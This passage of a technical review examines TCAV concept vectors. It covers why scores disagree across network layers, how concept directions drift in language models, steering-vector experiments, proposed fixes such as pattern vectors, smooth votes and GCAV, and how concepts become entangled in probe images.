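The vector $Ju$ is $u$ carried forward for this image. Both derivatives multiply the same gradient at the later layer, one by $Ju$ and the other by $v$. An image counts the same way in both scores as long as the two products have the same sign.

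Suppose the gradient at the later layer is $(1, 1)$, the carried vector is $Ju = (1, 0)$, and the CAV fitted at the later layer is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The two vectors are inconsistent, since they are 53 degrees apart, but their derivatives are 1 and 1.4, so the concept raises the class output at both layers. If the gradient is $(1, -1)$ instead, the derivatives are 1 and −0.2, so the concept raises the class output at the earlier layer and lowers it at the later one.

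How often this happens depends on the directions of the gradients. If they were equally likely to point in any direction, two vectors at an angle of $\theta$ degrees would give opposite signs for $\theta/180$ of the images. That is about 30% for the vectors above, 15% for vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.89, and 50% for vectors at right angles. Real gradients for one class tend to be similar, so two vectors may agree on nearly every image of one class and disagree on nearly every image of another.

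Two vectors can therefore be formally inconsistent without giving conflicting scores. Nicolson and colleagues do find conflicting scores, but they had to count them separately. Inconsistent vectors can even have the same effect on the output when each is added in full, because the resulting activations at the later layer may differ in ways that the layers after it do not pass on.

### Skip connections

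In the simplest convolutional networks, each layer replaces the previous layer's activations. Channel 7 of one layer then has no special relation to channel 7 of the next. ResNet-50 and all the language models below use skip connections instead, which means that a block of layers computes an update $B(a)$ and adds it to the activations it received:

$$f(a) = a + B(a), \qquad f(a + u) - f(a) = u + \big[B(a + u) - B(a)\big].$$

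ResNet-50 also applies a ReLU after the addition. If the block hardly reacts to $u$, the bracketed term is small and $v = u$ is nearly consistent. If the block reacts more, it adds a further change that can vary from input to input.

Each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which has one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) argues that because the stream is additive, directions from different layers share one space and researchers can compare them directly. A concept's direction may still change from layer to layer within that space.

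High similarity between activations doesn't show this either. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports a cosine similarity above 0.95 between the activations of adjacent late layers in a language model. But most of an activation vector's length can come from a part that all inputs share. Suppose texts without a concept have the activations $(10, 0, 0)$ at both layers, and texts with it have $(10, 1, 0)$ at the first and $(10, 0, 1)$ at the second. The activations of the texts with the concept then have a cosine of 0.99 between the layers, but the concept's directions, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, have a cosine of 0.

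### How far concept directions turn in language models

Two studies from 2026 measured the concept directions using differences of means rather than classifier weights. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, used a language model to write up to 90 short texts for each of 201 mathematical concepts, such as "group" or "metric space". Each concept's vector was the average activation on its texts minus the average over all concepts, computed in four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

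A concept's vectors at adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity faded over about 10 or 11 layers. Gangloff also built 20 "pseudo-concepts" from randomly chosen texts, and their vectors drifted at the same rate. So the drift is a property of the residual stream and has little to do with mathematics or any other particular concept.

Much of the change in concept vectors between layers is also the same for all concepts. Gangloff fitted one linear map between two layers on three quarters of the concepts and used it to predict the remaining concepts' vectors in the later layer.

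| Distance between layers | Cosine with no map | Cosine after the shared map |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four layers apart | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

This closely resembles the linear case of the theorem, in which one matrix $M$ maps every concept's vector from the earlier layer to the later one. The match is only suggestive, because Gangloff compared vectors fitted separately at each layer and did not add one at the earlier layer to measure its effect at the later one. Gangloff also warns that every layer's vectors come from the same texts, so any accident in the choice of texts appears at both layers and can make the map look better than it is. The map can also look worse than it is, because vectors from two halves of a concept's texts agreed only to about 0.70 in the middle layers, which limits the cosine that a single concept can reach.

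A concept's direction changes much more across widely separated layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 language models. For each concept, it divided a model's layers into regions, each around a local peak in how well the activations separate sentences with the concept from matched sentences without it. Each combination of concept and model had 2.21 regions on average, so a typical region covers a large part of the network. The mean cosine between the concept's directions at the first and last layers of a region was only 0.285, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 combinations. Estimation error alone would have given about 0.970.

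The mean cosine between the last layer of a region and the next layer was 0.828. This excludes regions that end at the model's last layer, because there the layer is compared with itself and the cosine is always 1. Henry withdrew several claims from the first version of this work, so I would want someone else to repeat it before relying on the exact figures.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. If each layer turned a vector in a new direction, a cosine of 0.89 between neighbouring layers would fall to 0.63 after four layers and 0.31 after ten. An analyst who fits a concept at two neighbouring layers of a transformer is therefore testing nearly the same direction twice, whereas directions fitted ten layers apart have little in common.

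### Adding a vector and following the change

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) report the closest test of the definition in a transformer. They studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer to improve the model's answers to mathematics problems when added at that layer alone. They then added a vector at one layer and recorded the change $f(a + u) - f(a)$ at every later layer.

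They compared this change with its average over all inputs and with the vector they had trained separately for the later layer, which plays the role of a second CAV. If the cosine with the average is 1, the direction of the change doesn't depend on the input, as the definition requires. The table gives both cosines for a vector added at layer 0 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Later layer | Cosine with the average change | Cosine with that layer's own vector |
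|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 27 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The change is almost uniform one layer later, so a vector in that layer can have nearly the same effect, at least in direction. For every starting layer in this model, the cosine was at least 0.8 after one layer. It then declined with distance but stayed at about 0.3 or more. In Llama3.1-8B-It, the cosine fell faster at first, from 0.84 after one layer to 0.24 at layer 11, then rose to 0.57 at the end.

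The last column shows that the separately trained vectors are not those partners. In ResNet-50, an optimised vector also came closer than an ordinary CAV, but the difference is larger here. This may be because Sinii and colleagues trained each vector to raise accuracy, which several different directions can do, whereas a CAV has to separate a given set of examples.

Yet these inconsistent vectors had similar effects. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14% on six mathematics benchmarks without steering, and between 35% and 40% with a single vector at any one of the first 23 layers. The average changes that the vectors caused at the end of the network were also similar, with cosines of at least 0.75 between any two starting layers except the last. The change caused by the last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 to the rest. That vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer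 with the word "To", and adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of that vector's gain.

Even the same vector sometimes works at several layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a direction that a sparse autoencoder had found at layer 28 of the language model Gemma-2-9B and added it at earlier layers. This changed the model's behaviour about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. The result is plausible because skip connections pass the added vector forward.

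Directions that look unrelated can also be connected. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) looked for cases where two directions, one already in the residual stream and one in the update that a block adds, together predict a third direction a layer later. Removing the update direction strongly affected the later direction in 38,125 such cases in the small language model Pythia-160M. In 88% of them, both earlier directions had a cosine below 0.7 with the later one. A low cosine between two layers' vectors is therefore weak evidence that they are unconnected. Testing for a connection requires adding or removing the earlier vector and measuring what changes downstream.

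## Why scores from different layers disagree and how researchers have tried to fix it

Differences between layers' vectors matter to an analyst when the scores lead to different conclusions, and Nicolson and colleagues found cases where they do. In the small network trained on Elements, they scored the concept "cross" for the class "solid red squares". The score was above the null at the fourth convolutional layer, so crosses seemed to raise the class output, but below the null at the next layer, so crosses seemed to lower it. The classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, so both layers encoded crosses.

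The correct answer is known for Elements, and it supports the later layer's score. Each picture has room for only four objects, so a cross is at best irrelevant to whether the picture contains a solid red square, and at worst takes up a place where one could have been. An analyst studying a network trained on photographs would have no such answer to check the scores against.

The same thing happened in ResNet-50 with "striped", where the classifiers were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. In the scored block closest to the output, stripes raised the outputs for "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes. Leopards have spots, so the vector in that block may represent patterned fur more than stripes, which is a reason not to trust its score just because it is nearest the output. Nicolson and colleagues also found at least one concept with conflicting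 scores for each of the classes "car wheel", "dock", "sidewalk" and "lionfish".

Nicolson and colleagues argue that vectors capture different aspects of a concept at different layers, which would mean that TCAV tests for something different at each one. Other researchers attribute the disagreement between scores to how analysts fit the vectors, or to how TCAV counts derivatives by their sign.

### How often layers contradict each other

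To count the contradictions, Nicolson and colleagues use a layer consistency score. Despite its name, it does not measure whether two vectors have the same effect when added to the activations. It only compares the directions of the TCAV scores:

$$S_{\text{consistent}} = \left|\,2\left(\frac{\text{layers with a score above the null}}{\text{all layers}} - 0.5\right)\right|.$$

If 6 of 8 layers are above the null, the result is $2 \times (0.75 - 0.5) = 0.5$. It is also 0.5 if 2 of 8 are above. The result is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of the null, and 0 if they are evenly split.

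| | Elements | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share of pairs at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Share of pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The ImageNet figures cover eight layers. If each layer's score were above or below the null at random, the mean would be about 0.27, and 93% of pairs would be at or below 0.5. So the layers agree far more often than they would by chance, but they still split substantially on roughly one pair in seven.

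The share is higher for Elements partly because its network has at most five usable layers. If one layer disagrees with the rest, the score drops to 0.6 with five layers and 0.5 with four, but only to 0.75 with eight.

The consistency score also misses some disagreements. Nicolson and colleagues define it only for a concept's significant results, so a concept with a significant effect at only one layer can still score 1. The "striped" result for tigers is an example. Because the score does not account for the size of each result, 0.51 and 0.99 count as full agreement when the null is 0.5.

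### A measure based on the size of the gap

Pattern vectors point along the difference of the group means. If tilted classifier weights cause much of the disagreement, these vectors should agree better from layer to layer. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *E-TCAV* and attributed much of the variation between repeated runs and between layers to the support vector machine.

They compare two layers by asking whether an analyst who calls a concept "important" above some threshold would say the same at both. The answer depends on the threshold, so they average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Take scores of 0.9 and 0.7. For thresholds below 0.7, the concept is important at both layers. For thresholds of 0.9 or more, it is important at neither. The layers therefore agree over a total length of $0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8$. In general, for scores $T_1$ and $T_2$,

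$$\min(T_1, T_2) + \big(1 - \max(T_1, T_2)\big) = 1 - |T_1 - T_2|.$$

The agreement score is one minus the mean difference in TCAV scores over all concepts. It can rank cases in the opposite order from the consistency score, as the following table shows for two layers with a null of 0.5.

| Scores at the two layers | Consistency score | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
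| 0.55 and 1.00 | 1 | 0.55 |

Aslam and colleagues highlight agreement above 0.75, which is a low bar. Two unrelated scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, differ by a third on average, which gives an agreement of 0.67. An agreement of 0.75 still allows an average gap of 0.25, which is the difference between a neutral score of 0.5 and a fairly strong 0.75.

They always compare a layer with the penultimate one, which holds the last activations before the network's final linear step. Nicolson and colleagues compared layers with each other more generally. The choice of comparison layer matters because TCAV scores are unusual at the penultimate layer.

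### Why scores just before the output are 0 or 1

The proof that a score must be 0 or 1 when only linear steps remain before the class output is short. Together, these steps form a single weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

$$h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k.$$

Its gradient is $w_k$, so the directional derivative along a concept vector $v$ is

$$S(x) = w_k \cdot v,$$

which is the same for every image $x$. The score is therefore 1 if this number is positive and 0 otherwise. $\blacksquare$

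At the penultimate layer, multiplying $w_k$ by $v$ once gives the score, so the analyst does not have to compute a gradient for each image. Aslam and colleagues propose using that score in place of the scores for the last five layers. In their timing tests, this cut the running time by 13% to 32%.

The result also changes the meaning of a score averaged over many vectors. At an ordinary layer, an average of 0.53 could mean that a concept helps about half the images. At a layer followed only by linear steps, it means that 53% of the vectors pointed one way and the rest pointed the other. The average then measures how unstable the vector is and contains no information about differences between images.

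One example comes from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Aslam and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair and then tested the concept "necktie". About 99.35% of the blond people in CelebA wear no necktie, so the researchers expected a network to treat neckties as evidence for the class "not blond". In InceptionV3, the only steps after the last convolutional block are average pooling, which averages each channel over all image positions, and the final weighted sum. Both are linear, so a concept vector from that block has the same effect on the class output for every image, and its score must be 0 or 1. The 30 vectors from the support vector machine had an average score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, which matches 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0. Nearly half of them therefore gave the wrong sign for every image in the class. All 30 pattern vectors scored 1.

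### Where pattern vectors agree better and where they don't

Aslam and colleagues tested three image classifiers and a language model. For each image classifier, they compared five late layers with the final average pooling layer. The table shows the mean agreement over those five layers, calculated from their results. SCDB is a synthetic dataset with ten shape concepts, in which large shapes contain smaller ones. "SVM" stands for support vector machine.

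| Network | CelebA: pattern | SVM | SCDB: pattern | SVM | ImageNet: pattern | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

On SCDB, pattern vectors greatly improve agreement for ResNet50 and DenseNet121, where the support vector machine's agreement of 0.65 is about what unrelated scores would give. The gain is larger still in RoBERTa, a language model trained to recognise toxic comments. With concepts such as "insult" and "obscene", pattern vectors had perfect agreement at all five layers tested, while the support vector machine's agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.70.

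Some of the agreement follows from algebra. The last blocks of InceptionV3 and ResNet50 come directly before average pooling, which is a linear step $P$. If the difference of means is $d$ before pooling, it is exactly $Pd$ after. The gradient is $P^\top w_k$ before pooling and $w_k$ after, so the derivative is $w_k \cdot (Pd)$ in both places, and the two scores must match if they use the same probe images. The agreement for these blocks was 1.000 on CelebA and ImageNet, and about 0.96 on SCDB. This is an advantage over the support vector machine, which fits a new boundary after pooling and can give a different score. But the agreement can't be used to judge how similarly the two layers treat a concept.

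Agreement is often low in layers further from the output. On SCDB, pattern vectors in the two earliest InceptionV3 blocks had agreements of only 0.24 and 0.26 with the penultimate layer. On CelebA, the last layer of DenseNet121 had an agreement of 0.20, although the layer before it had 0.999. This may be partly because each DenseNet layer adds a small group of new channels to those from earlier layers. A vector fitted to one layer's own output covers only that group.

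ImageNet is the clearest exception to the claim about support vector machines, because pattern vectors agreed less than the support vector machine's vectors at 9 of the 15 layers. In ResNet50, agreement at each block, starting nearest the output and moving away from it, was 1.00, 0.66, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.24 with pattern vectors and 0.95, 0.93, 0.80, 0.54 and 0.44 with the support vector machine. These figures all come from one concept, "stripes", tested on animal classes such as zebra, lion, leopard and tiger, so they may not hold for other concepts.

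Aslam and colleagues suspect that the difference of means gives a worse vector when the classification problem is complex, and recommend using the support vector machine then. This amounts to choosing the fitting method by how well the layers agree, which is risky if agreement is also used as evidence that the scores are right.

Noise is another possible explanation, because it lowers agreement between layers that truly agree and raises it between layers that truly conflict. Suppose a concept truly has a score of 1 at one layer and 0 at another. Precise vectors give an agreement of 0. If the vectors are noisy enough to reverse 30% of the votes at both layers, the average scores become 0.7 and 0.3, and the agreement rises to 0.6. The ImageNet results fit this explanation. Between repeated runs in ResNet50, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.047 with pattern vectors and 0.134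 with the support vector machine, yet the pattern vectors disagreed more across layers. At least in this case, unstable fitting can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

The perfect scores on CelebA are also somewhat suspect. In one of the tests, the networks classify faces as male or female, and the concepts are baldness, moustaches, lipstick and neckties. The pictures with lipstick are mostly of women, so the difference of means for "lipstick" contains most of what distinguishes women from men in the activations. A step along that vector will raise the output for "female" at any layer, whether or not the network uses the lips to classify faces.

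### What random negatives and the hard threshold add

Part of the disagreement comes from the random images in the negative sets. As an analyst adds more of them, the noise they cause in the TCAV score can level off above zero, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that this level varies by layer. They compared three layers of a small network that predicts income from census data. Adding random examples made the vectors more stable at all three layers, but the scores could remain noisy at a layer where many inputs had derivatives close to zero.

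In their curves for a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT, the standard deviation of the TCAV score with logistic regression levels off at about 0.08 at the second encoder layer and 0.15 at the fourth. With the difference of means, it levels off at about 0.02 at the second layer and practically zero at the fourth. This supports one of Aslam and colleagues' points, that the choice of classifier strongly affects how repeatable a score is.

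Random negatives don't explain the contradictions in Elements, though. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. Averaging 30 independent runs, as Nicolson and colleagues do, reduces that maximum to $0.5/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.09$, and reduces the 0.15 from the BERT example to below 0.03. Random negatives can easily push a score from just above the null to just below it, but they can't turn a strong positive effect into a strong negative one after that much averaging. Averaging also can't remove the effect of chance peculiarities in the positive images, because every run uses the same ones.

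The threshold at zero has a subtler effect that does survive averaging. Schnoor and colleagues model the derivative for one image as a true value $\mu$ plus noise from the choice of probe images. If $\sigma$ is the noise per example and $n$ is the number of examples used to fit a vector, the derivative comes out positive with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For a neutral concept, $\mu$ is 0 and the probability is one half for any $n$. For a concept with a small positive effect, the probability is somewhere between one half and 1, and it depends on the noise as well as on the effect.

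Noise alone can make two layers disagree. Suppose a concept truly raises the class output for every image at both layers, but the second layer is noisier. The table uses their model, treats all images of the class alike, and compares many vectors fitted on 50 examples each with one vector fitted on 1,500.

| | Less noisy layer | Noisier layer |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu/\sigma$ | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| TCAV score with the exact vector | 1 | 1 |
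| Average score, 50 examples per vector | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Average smooth score, one vector from 1,500 examples | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The ordinary averages, 0.92 and 0.64, suggest a strong effect at one layer and a weak one at the other, although the correct score is 1 at both. More runs would only make these averages more precise. Using more examples per vector would help, but splitting a fixed supply of images into many small sets leaves fewer examples for each vector.

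The last row uses the smooth vote that Schnoor and colleagues propose. For each image $x_i$, they divide the derivative by $\tau_i$, its standard deviation due to uncertainty about the vector, and then average the smooth votes:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right).$$

When $\kappa = 1$, an image whose derivative is twice its uncertainty contributes 0.98, and one whose derivative is a tenth of its uncertainty contributes 0.54. The usual score counts both as 1. With this setting, each term is the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the data and no prior preference for either sign. A smaller value, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, reproduces the average that $s$ separate runs would give. This is useful for comparison with older results, but it also shifts scores towards 0.5, as they did.

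Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and three training runs of the network's classification head. The setting that matches the multi-run average had the lowest variance of the four methods, and the ranking of concepts hardly changed. The experiment used activations from a single layer, so it doesn't show whether smooth votes make layers agree.

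The researchers built one reference vector from all images with an attribute and another that gave each species equal weight. The two could lead to very different scores because some attributes are much more common in certain species. They note that smoothing accounts for uncertainty about a vector but can't correct a vector that mixes the attribute with the species.

### Merging the layers' vectors into one

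He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) take a more direct approach in *GCAV* and combine the vectors from all layers into one. They were troubled by results such as those from one middle layer of GoogLeNet, where every concept they tested, including "dotted", had a high score for "zebra". An analyst who happened to choose that layer would conclude that dots matter to how the model classifies zebras.

Their method trains three components in sequence. It begins with an autoencoder for each layer, because vectors from different layers have different numbers of entries. Each autoencoder consists of an encoder network that converts a concept vector into 4,096 numbers (2,048 for ResNet50V2) and a decoder network that reconstructs the vector from them. Training makes the reconstruction point in nearly the same direction as the original.

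The compressed vectors have the same number of entries, but each entry still means different things at different layers. Another network therefore learns to align them through contrastive learning, which pulls together the vectors for one concept from different layers and pushes each away from vectors fitted to random images at the same layer. A penalty keeps the aligned vectors close to their values before alignment.

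The last component uses attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each input, to combine the aligned vectors for a concept into one merged vector. The decoders then translate the merged vector back into each layer's activations, where He and colleagues run TCAV as usual. The training loss for this step is

$$\mathcal{L} = 3 \times \operatorname{Var}(s_1, \dots, s_L) + \big(1 - \text{cosine similarity}\big).$$

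Here $s_1, \dots, s_L$ are the TCAV scores at the $L$ layers. The cosine similarity is between a layer's aligned vector and the merged vector translated back to that layer.

He and colleagues tested nine pairs of concept and class in each of three networks. In all 27 cases, the scores varied less between layers after merging. The table gives some of the results, with the spread measured as the standard deviation across layers.

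| Class, concept and network | Mean before | Mean after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, dotted, GoogLeNet | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| Zebra, striped, GoogLeNet | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| Zebra, zigzagged, GoogLeNet | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| Zebra, striped, ResNet50V2 | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| Zebra, zigzagged, ResNet50V2 | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
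| Zebra, striped, MobileNetV2 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| Zebra, zigzagged, MobileNetV2 | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| Honeycomb, honeycombed, MobileNetV2 | 0.572 | 0.511 | 0.106 | 0.018 |
| Honeycomb, stratified, MobileNetV2 | 0.474 | 0.508 | 0.066 | 0.017 |

The fall from 0.218 to 0.019 for "dotted" is unsurprising, because He and colleagues trained with a loss function that includes the variance of these same scores, at three times the weight of the other term. A vector that scored 0.5 at every layer would have no spread, and only the similarity term discourages that outcome.

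A better test is whether the merged scores distinguish relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. They do in GoogLeNet, where the gap between "striped" and "zigzagged" for zebras grew from 0.14 to 0.20. In ResNet50V2, the small gap disappeared and both concepts scored 0.597. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" scored higher than "striped" both before and after merging. He and colleagues list "zigzagged" among the irrelevant concepts that their method should suppress, although a zebra's stripes arguably look like zigzags. The honeycomb result in MobileNetV2 is harder to defend. "Honeycombed" was 0.10 ahead of "stratified" before merging, but afterwards they scored 0.511 and 0.508, so the most relevant concept for a honeycomb had almost no effect and was no longer clearly ahead.

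The contrastive step may contribute to this, because it separates each concept from random vectors but does nothing to separate concepts from one another. The variance term also ties the merged vector to a class, because it uses TCAV scores, which require one. Training therefore adapts the vector to the outputs it is supposed to test. An ordinary concept vector depends only on the probe images and the layer, so an analyst can use it to test any class.

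He and colleagues report one result that their loss function doesn't guarantee. They altered the probe images for "dotted" so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer resembled those for "striped". The ordinary score for zebras at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, but the merged score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Combining layers therefore gives some protection against a problem at one layer. The protection was weaker when averaged over all layers, where scores rose from 0.46 to 0.75 for ordinary vectors and from 0.37 to 0.53 for merged ones.

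### What an analyst can conclude from agreement

If a concept's score is clearly above the null at every layer tested, the conclusion does not depend on which of those layers the analyst chose. An analyst who tests only one layer can't rule out that the choice of layer determined the result.

Agreement across layers is weak evidence that the concept itself matters to the network. All layers share the same probe images, so a flaw in those images can affect every score in the same way. In the necktie test, for example, the people with neckties in CelebA are mostly men, and few of them are blond, so a vector fitted to their pictures probably also encodes male faces and dark hair. A network that made no use of neckties could still produce a score of 1 at every layer.

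Layers that agree also don't provide independent evidence. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and neighbouring layers in a network with skip connections can have nearly the same concept direction. If the step between two layers is purely linear, their pattern vectors have to agree. The same result in eight layers is therefore much weaker evidence than the same result in eight separate experiments, and an analyst would learn more by repeating the test with a new set of positive images.

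When scores from different layers disagree but are close to the null, noise is a likely cause, and pattern vectors, larger probe sets or smooth votes should help. When two layers have strong and opposite effects after 30 runs, which can happen even with accurate classifiers, the vectors more plausibly represent different things. It is more informative to report both scores and look for what each vector responds to, because merging the vectors would produce a middling score that describes neither layer.

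Researchers could test whether agreement between layers makes a score more trustworthy by using Elements, which has known right answers for 690 pairs of concept and class, unlike ImageNet. They could measure how often the result is correct when all the layers agree, and whether the layer nearest the output is correct more often than the others when they disagree.

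## Why the vector for one concept also carries others

The "necktie" vector from CelebA probably also encodes male faces. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. An entangled vector can be accurate on held-out images, pass the significance test and give the same score at every layer, even though part of that score is due to a concept other than the labelled one.

### How to define and look for it

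Take a vector $v_1$ fitted for one concept and the probe set of a second concept. Write $a_2^+$ for the activations of an image in the second concept's positive set and $a_2^-$ for those of an image in its negative set. The vector $v_1$ is entangled with the second concept if

$$a_2^+ \cdot v_1 > a_2^- \cdot v_1 \quad \text{for every such pair of images.}$$

The "red" vector is entangled with "triangle" if every picture in the triangle set scores higher along that vector than every picture in the negative set.

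Taken literally, this test is too strict to be of much use. A single exception means that a vector doesn't count as carrying the other concept. By the same test, most vectors wouldn't count as carrying even their own concept, since their classifiers are only 80 to 95% accurate. In practice, Nicolson and colleagues compare the distributions of these dot products or compare the two concepts' vectors directly.

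For the direct comparison, they fit $R$ vectors per concept, each with a different random negative set, and average the cosine similarities:

$$\text{similarity}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{1}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r \neq s} v_{c_1}^{\,r} \cdot v_{c_2}^{\,s},$$

where all vectors have length 1. With 30 vectors per concept, each average covers 870 pairs. Writing these averages in a grid, with one row and one column per concept, gives the similarity matrix. The sum leaves out pairs that share a negative set, so the diagonal compares a concept with itself across different negatives. Its values are below 1, and they are the natural ceiling for the rest of the grid.

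### Red and triangles

Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks on a simple version of Elements that had three colours, four shapes and three textures. The training sets differed only in how strongly red was associated with triangles.

| Training set | Rule | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | All combinations are equally likely | No positive association |
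| E2 | Only triangles can be red | Small and positive |
| E3 | Only triangles can be red, and all triangles are red | Close to a concept's similarity with itself |

They then scored every concept for the class "striped triangles". In the E1 network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, as they should. In the E2 network, "red" had a high score too, although the class has nothing to do with colour.

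Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. Of 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of them correctly, so they think the network is unlikely to use red. But the test images follow the rules of E2, so every red striped object in them is a striped triangle. The table compares two rules that a network could have learned.

| Striped object | Occurs in E2 | Rule A: triangular | Rule B: triangular or red |
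|---|---|---|---|
| Blue triangle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blue square | Yes | No | No |
| Red triangle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red square | No | No | Yes |

Both rules classify every object in E2 correctly. The network needs shape to classify blue and green objects, but its perfect accuracy doesn't show whether it also uses red. Testing it on red striped squares would. The high score for red doesn't show this either, because a "red" vector that contains "triangle" would get a high score even from a network that ignores colour. I would therefore call the score uninterpretable, which is a weaker claim than calling it false, but an analyst should distrust it either way.

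The rise in similarity from E1 to E3 could also come from either the training images or the probe images, because the experiment changes both together. The positive images for "red" contain only red objects, and in E2 these are all triangles. In E3 the positive images for "red" and "triangle" are the same kind of picture, so the two vectors would be nearly identical in any network. Fitting the vectors in all three networks on the probe images from E1, which include red squares and blue triangles, would show how much of the rise comes from the networks.

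### Concepts that travel together in the probe images

The effect of the probe images is easiest to calculate for pattern vectors, since these are differences of means. As an illustration, suppose that the first concept adds $d_1$ to the activations whenever it is present, and the second adds $d_2$. The second concept appears in 80% of the positive images and 30% of the negative ones. The difference of the means is then

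$$(d_1 + 0.8\,d_2) - 0.3\,d_2 = d_1 + 0.5\,d_2.$$

Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$, and let the class output have the gradient $(-0.2, 1)$. The first concept lowers the output, with a derivative of −0.2, but the derivative along the fitted vector $(1, 0.5)$ is $-0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3$. If all images of the class have this gradient, the TCAV score is 1 when it should be 0. More images don't correct this, because they only make the estimate of $d_1 + 0.5\,d_2$ more precise. The error depends on the gap between the percentages of images that contain the second concept in the two sets. In this example, any gap above 20 points reverses the sign. If the second concept is equally common in both sets, it cancels out.

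In ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues found that the vectors most similar to the one for "field" were those for "grass" and "earth", and the vectors most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Fields consist largely of grass and earth, but the link between hedges and sidewalks is more accidental, since many of the probe pictures for "hedge" show one next to a path or road. Both kinds of link look the same in a similarity matrix, so telling them apart requires looking at the pictures.

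Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to measure how much a concept's vector depends on the things that appear alongside it. They fitted a classifier for each of 148 objects, such as "horse", in a late layer of ResNet-50. They then collected 50 images without horses that the classifier had mistaken for horses, and fitted a second classifier with these images as the positive examples. Although the second classifiers were trained without any images of their objects, they still detected them with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for each object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which both appear in bathrooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

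Some of that resemblance comes from the procedure. The mistakes are images that the first classifier scored as horse-like, so choosing them passes on information about horses. Using the same negative images for both classifiers also makes their vectors more alike. The pictures are stronger evidence that the vectors mix concepts. The images that best matched the ordinary "car" vector showed whole street scenes, and images generated to match it contained road and vegetation. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the part of the "car" vector that overlapped with the second vector, the road and vegetation became much fainter. Pattern vectors gave practically the same pictures as classifier weights, so the choice of fitting method was not the main problem in this case.

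Chen, Bei and Rudin pointed out in 2020 that correlated concepts make it hard to get a vector for one concept alone. Their training method, concept whitening, lines up each axis of a layer with a named concept. But Zhou and Gerych note in *ConceptBasis* (2026) that each axis still comes from the average of the concept's example images, so an axis for "airplane" also captures sky.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, fitted vectors for the same 32 concepts in the same network with two photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well in both, but the two vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 on average, and −0.02 for "rock". The researchers suspect this is because the collections differ so much in content. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of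 ADE20k images. Noise in the fits could also lower the similarity, and comparing vectors fitted on two halves of one collection would show how much.

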